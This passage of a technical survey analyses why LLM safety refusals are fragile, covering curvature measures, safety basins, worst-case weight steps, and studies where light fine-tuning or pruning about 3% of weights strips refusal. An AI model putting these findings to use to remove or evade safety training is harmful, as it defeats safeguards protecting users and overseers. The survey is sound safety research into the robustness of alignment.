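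Their comparison between refusals is more informative. They measured how far the main directions of one refusal's gradient overlap with those of the average gradient over a larger safety set. For three general refusals and four models, the overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means one set of directions contains the other. Different refusals seem to push the weights in similar directions.

### Why safety training makes refusal look flat

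Guo and colleagues next trained the model for five passes over the 10,000 refusals. This lowered its attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful prompts, from 6.2% to 0%. The largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher fell by a factor of roughly 100 across most layers. Under the quadratic rule, the weights could now move ten times as far before the distribution of answers changed by the same amount.

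In a model that outputs probabilities, greater confidence alone lowers the curvature. Researchers still often take low curvature as a sign of stability. *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution* (2026), for example, uses the largest Hessian eigenvalue to judge how stable a language model is when values conflict, and treats a small eigenvalue as a sign of a wide basin.

In the earlier yes-or-no example, the model had a single parameter w. Now let the two answers be refusing, with probability p, and complying. Let w be the difference between their scores, which depends on all the weights and determines p as before. If J is the gradient of w with respect to the weights, the true Fisher matrix is

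F = p(1 − p)JJᵀ.

If the dataset contains only refusals, the empirical Fisher matrix is (1 − p)²JJᵀ. Both matrices have rank one whatever p is, but the factor in front shrinks as the model grows more certain:

| Probability of refusing | Score difference w | True Fisher factor | Empirical Fisher factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
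| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

When p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the empirical factor becomes 100 times smaller and the true factor about 9 times smaller, but w, which is zero when compliance is as likely as refusal, only doubles. A hundredfold fall in measured curvature could therefore come from a modest gain in safety margin.

This is more likely because the test prompts came from the safety training set, so the model had been trained on those refusals five times before the second measurement. Kunstner and colleagues warn that when a flexible network fits its training examples almost perfectly, the individual gradients and the empirical Fisher approach zero, while the Hessian generally does not. In the two-way choice above, the true Fisher also shrinks, but much more slowly than the empirical Fisher. New harmful prompts, with answers sampled from the model, would give a fairer measure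 of how much flatter refusal had become.

The effect of confidence on curvature is well established in image classifiers. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives an exact formula for the total curvature of one layer's weights. The formula includes the sum of p(1 − p) over all classes, where p is the probability the network assigns to each class. This sum is close to zero when the network is confident and close to one when it guesses evenly among many classes.

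*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) shows that the loss can become flatter while a network's raw scores become more sensitive to changes in the weights. In a small network trained with the usual probability-based loss, the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell at the end of training as the predictions became more confident. During the same period, the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, which measures this sensitivity, kept rising.

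Flatter models aren't always better either. In *Flatness is a False Friend*, Granziol (2020) trained a simple handwritten-digit classifier with a penalty on large weights, set at three strengths. The penalty makes it harder for the model to become extremely confident. As the penalty increased from zero to its highest value, the largest eigenvalue rose from 12.3 to 15.8, and accuracy on held-out digits rose from 93.5% to 94.1%.

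### What 100 harmless examples do

If the extra safety training had made refusal ten times as hard to dislodge, refusal should have held up well under light fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues tested this with 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Full fine-tuning ran for five passes in batches of 20, or 25 updates in all. They repeated the test with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and with versions trained on only 256 safety examples.

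| Model | Extra safety examples | ASR before and after | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | None | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 256 | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5% → 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 10,000 | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1% → 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 256 | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0% → 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10,000 | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7% → 68.7% |

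The version of Llama trained on 10,000 refusals was somewhat more robust than the original, while the Qwen version was slightly less robust than its original. Neither result looks like a tenfold increase in the distance to failure.

Safety also collapsed in other set-ups. With 100 instructions from another harmless dataset, Dolly, the final ASR was between 64.5% and 79.6%. The ASR of a Llama model that learned to refuse from pairs of better and worse answers rose from 0% to 67.0%, and 5,000 Alpaca examples raised it only to 67.9%. On a separate benchmark, StrongReject, the 10,000 refusals had raised the share of harmful prompts that did not get an unsafe answer from 44.8% to 90.5%. The 100 harmless examples lowered it to 47.0%.

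Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild by comparison. That is fair for Qwen, which lost between three and five points on MMLU, but all three Llama versions lost between 13.6 and 15.9 points. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, and the Llama models lost between about 31% and 42% of their lead over guessing. The team had first trained Llama on SciQ, and its accuracy on that task also fell, from 90.9% to 77.4%. The fine-tuning evidently damaged much more than refusal.

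Such collapses might happen because a few harmless-looking examples have gradients that conflict with safety. To test this, the team ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of openly harmful training data, and fine-tuned Llama on the 100 that matched least. The attack success rate (ASR) still reached 52.7% to 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. A second ranking method gave 61.8% to 70.6%, and the version trained on 10,000 refusals had a higher ASR with that method's supposedly safer examples than with random ones. Avoiding conflicting examples can reduce the damage but doesn't prevent the collapse.

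Fine-tuning also changed the curvature. In the last layer's down matrix, which writes the feed-forward result back into the layer's output, the largest eigenvalue rose by a factor of 11.2 for safety and 1.2 for science questions. In most middle layers, the safety eigenvalues fell further. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning sharpens a small output-side pathway that refusal depends on.

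Lower confidence could account for part of the rise. In the two-way model, the empirical factor (1 − p)² grows 11.2 times when p drops from 0.99 to 0.967. A model that has stopped refusing assigns less probability to refusals, so its gradients on them should get longer. Its science answers suffered less, and their curvature barely rose. The gap between the 11.2-fold and 1.2-fold rises may therefore partly reflect that the model lost more of its refusal behaviour than of its science knowledge.

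But falling confidence should raise the curvature in every layer, because every layer's gradient starts from the same error at the output. The continued flattening in the middle of the network needs another explanation, so the location of the change is more informative than its size. Guo and colleagues measured the curvature before and after fine-tuning but not during the 25 updates, so their data can't show whether the last layer sharpened before refusal failed or as a result.

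### Is the last layer responsible?

The team looked for the cause inside the network by examining the model's activations just before it writes the first token of its answer. They converted the activations after each layer into token scores with the model's final matrix, a technique called the logit lens. The refusal margin is the highest score among a set of refusal tokens minus the highest score among a set of compliance tokens.

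In the safety-trained model, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. This suggests that fine-tuning left some of the refusal signal in place and strengthened a competing one.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares a Llama-3 model's loss surface along two directions in weight space before and after LoRA fine-tuning. The structure of the surface changed by 12.8% for harmful content and by 72.0% for general data, which is evidence that the structure for harmful content largely survives fine-tuning.

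Guo and colleagues then used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another as it processes the same prompt. Copying the activations after the final layer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the difference in refusal margin. The reverse swap made the margin negative. They take this as proof that the final layer controls whether the model refuses or complies.

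The experiment can't establish that. After the final layer, only a normalisation step and the final matrix remain before the token scores. Replacing the activations at that point replaces almost everything that determines the first token, so the result would be close to 100% even if all the important changes had happened in layer 10. We should also expect the effect to grow with depth, as it did, because later activations include the contributions of all earlier layers. A more direct test would be to restore the old weights in the final layer alone and check whether refusal returns.

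### Quick repair and partial protection

Refusal was about as easy to restore as to remove. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to return the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in both model families. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting Llama's answer with "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, lowered its ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version trained on 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version trained on 10,000.

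Zhang and colleagues restored a model's refusals by training it on a single example. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, which raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 95.5%. Ten passes over one refusal then lowered it to 0%. The result depended on which refusal they used. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, general refusals lowered the ASR from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, but one about malware lowered it only to 16.4%. This suggests that refusals don't all push the weights in exactly the same direction.

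Zhang and colleagues also repaired models using only the top 20 singular directions of the refusal's gradient in each weight matrix, and put the "intrinsic dimension" of safety below 20. But their method moves all the matrices together in fixed proportions, so each repair is a step along one direction in weight space. The result shows that a simplified version of one gradient is enough to restore refusal, but it doesn't measure how many directions could destroy it.

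Guo and colleagues found that MMLU scores changed little after the 50-example repair, but in two of the eight cases the score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, fell by more than ten points. These benchmarks don't measure whether the repaired models had started refusing harmless requests.

They also tried two gentler ways to fine-tune. One was LoRA with rank 32. The other, ASAM (adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation), computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which favours flat regions. These are the results for the Llama version trained on 10,000 refusals, which had an ASR of 0% and an MMLU score of 63.1% beforehand:

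| Method | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 53.2% | 35.8% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the protection to lower sharpness on the output side, but they report no curvature measurements for the ASAM and LoRA models. ASAM flattens the loss on the fine-tuning data, which doesn't necessarily flatten anything related to refusal. The methods that preserved more safety also preserved more general knowledge, so a simpler explanation is that these methods changed the model less.

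LoRA fine-tuning provides the best evidence that refusal is unusually fragile. After training on 5,000 examples, the model had the same MMLU score as before but gave unsafe answers to almost a third of the harmful prompts. General damage to the model can't easily explain those answers, though it might after full fine-tuning.

### Low-rank but not stiff

Guo and colleagues' measurements suggest that the safety Fisher is low-rank but, after safety training, no longer stiff. The evidence for low rank, the values of R(k), comes from the model before the extra safety training, and the low curvature comes from the model after it. Rank and scale are separate properties, so the curvature could have become more or less concentrated as it shrank.

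If it did stay concentrated, the formula F = p(1 − p)JJᵀ shows how the two can both occur. Refusal is most sensitive to changes along J. Safety training raises p, which shrinks p(1 − p) without removing J. Close to the trained weights, a small step along J changes almost nothing, because the model is nearly certain to refuse either way. A longer step along J can still bring w to zero.

In that case the quadratic rule gives false reassurance. At p = 0.999, it predicts that moving w to zero would change the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.024. The actual divergence is 0.685, almost 30 times as large, because the curvature is low at the starting point and rises on the way to the tipping point.

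The shortest distance to that tipping point is roughly w divided by the length of J, so it depends on J as well as on confidence. Suppose safety training raises p from 0.9 to 0.99 while the length of J doubles from 10 to 20. The true curvature falls from 9 to about 4, and the empirical curvature falls from 1 to 0.04. But the distance barely changes, from 0.22 to 0.23, so the safeguard would be no harder to remove even though it would look up to 25 times as flat.

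Real refusals are many tokens long, which makes the Fisher matrix an even less direct measure of safety. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. A well-trained model may be almost certain to refuse but about equally likely to begin with "I can't help with that" or "I'm sorry, but I can't assist". The stiffest directions could then be those that change the wording, while the direction that turns refusal into compliance adds very little to the curvature. Low curvature after safety training therefore doesn't show that refusal is robust, and finding a low rank doesn't mean that anyone has found the directions that would break it.

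## Random and worst-case changes to the weights

A more direct way to test how easily refusal breaks is to move the weights a known distance and then give the model harmful prompts. Language models keep refusing after long steps in random directions, but much shorter steps in well-chosen directions can make them stop refusing.

### How far a random step goes along a few directions

We can take a random step in n dimensions by drawing n independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and rescaling the resulting vector to the desired length. This favours no direction, so each coordinate receives 1/n of the squared length on average, and any fixed d-dimensional subspace receives d/n.

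Suppose refusal in a model with 8 billion parameters depends only on ten directions, each with a curvature of 100. A random step puts 10/8,000,000,000 of its squared length into those directions, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁹. By the quadratic rule, a step of length 0.1 entirely within the ten directions changes the output distribution by 0.5. A random step of the same length changes it by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 800 million times less. The random step would need to be about 28,000 times as long to produce the same change.

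Experiments usually add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. In a model with n weights, this moves the model a total distance of about σ√n, but only about σ along any one direction fixed in advance. With seven billion weights and σ = 0.003, the total distance is about 251, while the distance along any such direction is typically about 0.003.

On average, the noise changes the output distribution by ½σ² times the sum of all the eigenvalues. Ten directions with curvature 100 have the same sum as a million directions with curvature 0.001, so we can't tell from the average change whether a network has a few stiff directions or many slightly curved ones.

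The variation in damage between random steps is more informative. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) derives a formula for this variation when the loss is quadratic. If all the curvature lay in ten equally stiff directions, the damage from random steps of equal length would have a standard deviation of about 45% of its mean. With a million such directions, it would be 0.14%.

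### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* for the region around a model's weights in which the model stays safe. They moved the weights of four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters along random directions, scaling the step in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. At each point they gave the model 80 harmful prompts and searched its answers for refusal phrases. The attack success rate stayed near its original level for some distance and then rose almost all at once.

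A keyword search for refusals also counts gibberish as unsafe, because gibberish contains no refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced gibberish when the step was half the size of the weights. But when the step was a quarter of their size, in one direction, the model solved a simple sum correctly and wrote a guide to making computer viruses. In the opposite direction, it refused to help with viruses but got confused by the sum. At least in this example, refusal and general ability failed at different points.

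Peng and colleagues measured the basin with a score, VISAGE, which averages the model's safety over the whole range of steps. Llama-2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna, another chat model, scored 73.3. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate on a larger set of prompts was 85.2% for Llama-2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. The model with the lower score was more vulnerable, as predicted, but a four-point difference between two models is weak evidence that the score predicts vulnerability to fine-tuning. The basin also depends on the instructions placed before the user's request. Removing them lowered an early Mistral model's score from 74.1 to 20.8.

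Accuracy on three academic subjects changed more gradually, so the team concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety. Chen, Wei and colleagues challenged that conclusion in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025). They tested chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model on general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and refusal (AdvBench). All four abilities had basins when the models wrote out answers and a judge marked them right or wrong, or safe or unsafe. They attributed the earlier, more gradual curves to scoring based on answer probabilities.

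In Llama and Qwen, the refusal basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge, but in Mistral it was much narrower. In Llama and Qwen, coding was more fragile than either. Qwen's coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.86 at a noise scale of 0.002, 0.74 at 0.004 and zero at 0.006.

Different random directions gave nearly identical results, so the team plotted only one for each model. If ten shared directions caused most of the damage, we would expect the results to vary more. The edge of the basin therefore probably reflects small amounts of damage along very many directions. Llama-2's answers differed on opposite sides of its starting point, which is a reason for some caution about this conclusion, although that comparison used only one prompt of each kind.

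Chen and colleagues also concluded from 100,000 random samples, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score intact at a noise scale of 0.01. The basin's width is less certain than its existence, because their figures for the noise scale don't agree. Elsewhere they describe the safety score as constant only up to 0.001, and they give both 0.003 and 0.03 as the scale used for the same theoretical calculation.

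Even if every sampled direction were safe, a few dangerous ones could still exist. Random directions in billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular to any ten directions fixed in advance, so the sample would practically never include a step mainly along those ten.

### The cliff in the worst direction

Chen and colleagues used gradient-based optimisation to search for the step that raised the loss most, keeping it the same length as the random steps. All four abilities collapsed in all three models, even at the smallest step size they plotted.

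This shows that the models are highly sensitive along at least one direction, but not that there are only a few such directions. The search returns only the worst direction it finds, so there might be thousands of perpendicular directions that are nearly as bad. Counting them would require repeating the search while excluding the directions already found, and checking how quickly the damage declined.

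The worst direction is not specific to safety either, since moving along it also destroys the model's mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A model that can no longer write sensible answers has lost its refusals, but it also can't give useful harmful instructions. This leaves open whether any direction damages refusal and spares the rest, which researchers have also studied by pruning, or deleting selected weights.

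The smallest worst-case step may also have been too long to damage some abilities while sparing others. If the team used the same spacing as in its table of random steps, the smallest noise scale was 0.0005, which corresponds to a distance of about 42. That is 13 times as far as the longer of the two Alpaca fine-tuning runs moved the weights. A much shorter step in the same direction might have damaged some abilities before others.

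Basins do provide a guarantee against the worst direction, but only over a tiny distance. Let P be the average score of copies of the model with noise of scale σ added to their weights. If the original weights then move a distance r in any direction, the average score of the noisy copies is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With P = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at a distance of only 0.0038. Chen and colleagues put the guaranteed region at about 0.01, which is still shorter than every fine-tuning run they measured. The limit is so small because the noise moves the model only about σ along each direction, and so provides little information about what lies further away.

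### Where fine-tuning falls

Fine-tuning follows gradients, so its direction is neither random nor chosen to do the most damage. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B by extending the line from the original weights through the fine-tuned ones. The basin along the line to an official long-context version of the model was much like the one along random directions. It was narrower and steeper along the line from fine-tuning on Alpaca's everyday instructions. Refusal collapsed quickly along the line from ten training steps on harmful AdvBench data, while the basins for the other three abilities remained wide.

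They call only the first kind "benign", because its training data resembled the original data. However, Alpaca contains no harmful content either. The official version probably also received some safety training, which would help explain why it kept refusing.

The distances make the difference between directions especially clear:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random noise at a scale of 0.003 | 251 |
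| Official long-text version | 152 |
| Return to the base model | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 |

The team observes that all these fine-tuning runs stay inside the basin's radius. It conjectures that benign fine-tuning within that radius preserves earlier abilities, reasoning that training meant to improve a model should do less harm than random noise. But a step of 26, only a tenth of the basin's radius, takes the weights back to the base model and undoes all the later instruction and safety training.

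The harmful run moved the weights by 0.071, about 1/3,500 of the radius. But all of that movement was in one direction, and it was about 24 times as far as random noise at a scale of 0.003 typically moves the weights along that direction. A model can therefore withstand a random step of 251 and still be vulnerable to a much shorter fine-tuning step. The radius measured with random noise is a poor guide to how far fine-tuning can safely move the weights, unless the fine-tuning also spreads its movement almost evenly over billions of directions.

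In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-2-7B also has an uneven basin. It is wide along the "alignment direction", which is the difference in weights between the safety-trained model and its counterpart without safety training, and narrow along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They describe movement perpendicular to the alignment direction as dangerous in general. But nearly every random direction is perpendicular to it, and random steps are mostly safe, so the harmful direction must be dangerous for some more specific reason.

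Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that training on a harmless-looking task can move a model's weights in a direction along which the refusal basin is narrow. They computed one direction from training on code with hidden security flaws and another from training on correct code for the same requests. The refusal basin was much narrower along the first direction, while the basin for general knowledge was similarly wide along both. Earlier work had found that training on such flawed code can make a model give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects.

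### Larger models and larger basins

In the same study, basins widened with model size. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had no clear basin, and the 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion one. Width here is the amount of noise added to each weight, so the difference isn't simply due to a larger model spreading a step over more dimensions. By the quadratic rule, a basin twice as wide would have a quarter of the total curvature. Peng and colleagues likewise found a wider safety basin in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 than in the 7-billion one, with noise scaled to the size of each layer's weights.

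Longer training may not have the same effect as a larger model. Chen and colleagues saw the basin widen while they trained a 127-million-parameter model. But Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that the same amount of noise harmed a model's predictions more the longer they trained it. Their models had 15 to 90 million parameters. They trained the main one, with 30 million parameters, on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter, while Chen and colleagues stopped at roughly 160. The basin might widen early in training and narrow later, but differences in how the two teams scaled the noise could also explain the disagreement.

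Chen and colleagues propose enlarging basins with an optimiser called GO. It adds fresh random noise to the weights before each gradient computation, then applies the update to the original weights. This trains the model to work well throughout a neighbourhood of its weights. Adding noise at a scale of 0.035 to the weights raised the loss from 3.05 to 7.41 for a small model trained in the usual way, but only from 3.11 to 3.52 for one trained with GO.

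In a longer run, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the loss on the original kind of text from 2.94 to 3.49 with ordinary training and from 2.97 to 3.37 with GO. GO reduced forgetting, but these models were too small and simple to test refusal. GO could leave a few stiff directions in place if they contribute little to the average damage from random noise, because that average is what it lowers.

A basin's volume is just as insensitive to its width along a few directions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* notes that the largest radius found dominates estimates of a basin's volume in high dimensions. Making a basin a thousand times narrower along ten directions would reduce its volume by a factor of 10³⁰, but in a model with 8 billion parameters, narrowing every direction by less than one part in 100 million would have the same effect.

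### Curvature and the distance to the edge

Whether a basin has a flat floor depends partly on how researchers score answers. Chen and colleagues found flat floors and steep edges with pass-or-fail scores, but smooth slopes when they used the probabilities of answers. If a model can only refuse or comply, and always chooses the more likely answer, its probability of refusing can fall from 99.9% to 51% without changing its pass-or-fail score. The score changes only when that probability drops below 50% and the model complies.

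They argue that this threshold effect is only part of the explanation. Noise changed how Qwen worded its refusals to help hack a government database, but every version they show still refused. So the basin includes models that write different text with the same practical meaning. This doesn't rule out a threshold, because the margin between refusing and complying can be large even when the margin between two polite refusals is small.

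Scores on other tasks are less steady. Gan and Isola (*Neural Thickets*, 2026) added noise at a scale of 0.001 to Qwen2.5 models and found that some random changes improved accuracy on a task while others reduced it. The share that helped grew with model size. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, 2026) show that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. They obtained most of the same gains without changing any weights by adding random shifts directly to those scores, keeping the best versions and combining their answers by vote. Random noise can therefore shift next-token scores enough to change some answers, even inside a basin.

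Curvature at the starting point describes only the beginning of the slope. Take again a model that either refuses or complies, and let the refusal margin w be 4, which means it refuses with a probability of 98.2%. The table gives three ways the margin might change as the weights move a distance x along some direction:

| Refusal margin at distance x | Fisher curvature at the start | Distance to failure |
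|---|---|---|
| 4 − 2x | 0.071 | 2 |
| 4 − 2x + x² | 0.071 | Never fails |
| 4 − x² | 0 | 2 |

The first two directions have the same curvature, but refusal fails along the first and not the second. The third has no curvature at the start, yet refusal fails along it at the same distance as along the first.

Scherlis and Belrose found signs of such a mismatch in a network with 4,810 parameters. They measured how far they could move the weights in many directions before the predictions changed by a set amount. To find directions that allowed more movement, they favoured those that were flat according to the Fisher matrix. This worked hardly better than choosing directions at random, while using only the curvature of individual weights worked much better. They suspect that the flattest directions at the starting point are slightly misaligned with those that allow the most movement, but they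 could not explain why using the curvature of individual weights helped so much.

Low curvature at the starting weights did not protect the safety-trained Llama that Guo and colleagues studied. To learn how close such a model is to failure, researchers need to follow the path that fine-tuning takes and test refusal along the way.

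## Whether the sensitive directions belong to safety alone

Moving along the worst directions that Chen and colleagues found destroyed other abilities along with refusal, so freezing those directions would also block useful training. Defences that protect a set of safety directions during fine-tuning, such as *SafeAnchor*, need directions that other abilities don't depend on. Experiments that delete weights suggest that some such directions exist, but comparisons of how different kinds of training change the weights suggest that the main safety directions are shared with other abilities.

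### Weights that matter mostly to refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched for safety-specific weights in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat models. They scored each weight twice by estimating how much setting it to zero would change the model's loss, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. Many weights scored high on both, so the team looked for those that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. They also ran a version of this comparison on components of each weight matrix. Each component writes to a single direction in the layer's output.

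About 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the components, mattered to safety but little to general ability. Without those weights, the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate rose from 0% to nearly 100%, while its average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. Guessing would score about 0.375 on these tests, so a drop to 0.5 would lose almost 40% of the model's lead over guessing. Removing components gave cleaner evidence, because in one case the attack success rate reached 71% while accuracy was still 0.58. Any answer without a refusal phrase counted as unsafe, which would include gibberish, but a model that scores as well as before is probably not writing gibberish.

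Deleting the weights with the highest refusal scores, whatever those weights did for ordinary instructions, had a very different result. Safety disappeared, but accuracy also fell to about 0.35. Deleting only the most important refusal component in each matrix lowered accuracy to 0.38, and both figures are close to chance. The parts of Llama-2 that refusal relied on most were therefore parts that its other abilities also relied on, and the safety-specific parts were those left after excluding these. The overlap was smaller in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers.

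None of this measures stiffness, because setting a weight to zero moves it by its full size, and a move that large can have a large effect even if the curvature at the starting point is low. The 3% is also a small share of the weights but not a few directions, since it amounts to about 200 million weights in the smaller model.

### Freezing the important weights

If refusal depended on a small set of weights, keeping those weights fixed ought to protect it. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores in the 7-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the rest on harmless Alpaca instructions. These are the resulting attack success rates:

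| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped against fine-tuning on ten examples but hardly at all against a hundred, even with two thirds of the weights frozen. The team suggests that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the existing safety mechanism.

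A simpler possibility is that the sensitive directions mix very many weights, as they did in the biological models. Suppose refusal depends on one stiff direction, and the frozen weights hold 90% of its squared length. Training can still move the other weights along their part of that direction. The curvature there is a tenth of the original, so by the quadratic rule the weights have to move √10 (about 3.2) times as far for the same effect. That would slow a short fine-tuning run but might not stop a longer one. Freezing individual weights is therefore a weak test of whether protecting the right directions would work.

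*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also supports specificity. It compared safety updates with the main singular directions of the model's weight matrices. The similarity was typically below 0.1 for safety training with LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, so the separation depends on the training method. The result also concerns only the main singular directions, which may not be the ones that arithmetic or general knowledge is most sensitive to.

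### Useful and harmful training overlap

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied the changes that training makes to the weights. They used five models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix they subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's, which gives the update from all the training in between, safety training included. Singular value decomposition splits this update into components ordered by size. If the columns of U are the output directions of the k largest components, the matrix

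P = UUᵀ

keeps the part of any later update that writes to those directions and removes the rest.

The team then fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. The harmful fine-tuning moved the weights along the main directions of the first update no more than the mathematics did. If those directions were specific to safety, it should have moved the weights along them more. In both cases, the share of the new update's squared length that P kept grew in proportion to k, and random directions kept just as much.

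The part inside the main directions nevertheless had more effect on behaviour than a random part of equal size. In Llama-2 7B, the full mathematics update raised accuracy on GSM8K from 0.20 to 0.30. Keeping only the main quarter of the output directions gave 0.24, and keeping a random quarter gave 0.23. The full harmful update raised a harmfulness score, on which 1 is harmless and 5 is most harmful, from 1.74 to 3.41. The main quarter gave 2.34 and the random quarter 1.91. Expressed as shares of the full effect, the results for all five models are:

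| Model | Maths gain kept, main quarter | Maths gain kept, random quarter | Harm kept, main quarter | Harm kept, random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the main directions amplify useful and harmful training alike. The results for the two smallest models fit that conclusion well. In the three larger models, the main directions kept about three or more times as much of the harm as random directions did, but either slightly more or less of the maths gain. This might mean that the main directions are partly specific to safety, but the evidence is weak because the maths gains were small. For Qwen2.5 7B the whole gain was seven points, so a one-point difference in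 accuracy changes the share kept by 14 percentage points.

A more practical test used training data that were 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. The team tried to filter out the harm by removing the main directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they removed random directions, but accuracy in mathematics fell faster.

Llama-2's possible sign of specificity also disappeared with the mixed data. Keeping the main quarter gave a harmfulness score of 1.91, the same as keeping a random quarter. Qwen2.5 7B still showed a difference, scoring 1.55 with the main quarter and 1.40 with the random one.

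Because ordinary chat training teaches much besides safety, the team also trained some of the base models only on safe answers and repeated the analysis. They also analysed a model trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and ten layers of one Qwen model separately. None of these analyses produced a clean separation. MMLU scores stayed about the same in the two models they checked, and refusals of harmless prompts were rare, so general damage or excessive caution probably doesn't explain the results.

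### What the overlap measure compares

The main directions of the chat update might simply have been the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates with one another. For two updates V and W, they took the smallest set of output directions that holds a chosen share of each update's squared size. If the columns of Q_V and Q_W are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those sets, with k_V and k_W columns, the mode subspace overlap is

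MSO = ‖Q_VᵀQ_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 when the sets are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of one half. For random sets in d dimensions, the expected value is max(k_V, k_W)/d.

A safety subspace should appear as an overlap between the updates from chat training, which adds safety, and harmful fine-tuning, which removes it. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but this pair never overlapped the most in any layer of any model. In the layers the team highlights, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. In the models trained only on safe answers, the useful and safety updates did.

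Useful and harmful training could overlap partly because both runs started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, whereas the chat update started from the base model and came from the developer's much longer training. But a shared starting point can't explain why, in the models trained on safe answers, the useful update overlapped more with the earlier safety update than the harmful update did.

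More seriously, the measure compares only the output side of each update. Suppose one kind of training adds ucᵀ to a weight matrix and another adds ueᵀ, where c and e are perpendicular. Both changes write to the direction u, so their overlap is 1. But they respond to different inputs, and they are perpendicular as directions in weight space. Safety training could differ from other training on the input side, since a model has to refuse some requests and not others.

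The subspaces are also very large. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a quarter of the output directions account for 1,024 × 4,096, or about 4.2 million, dimensions of weight space, and 1% of them account for about 160,000. A much smaller set of safety-specific directions could exist inside a subspace that useful training also relies on.

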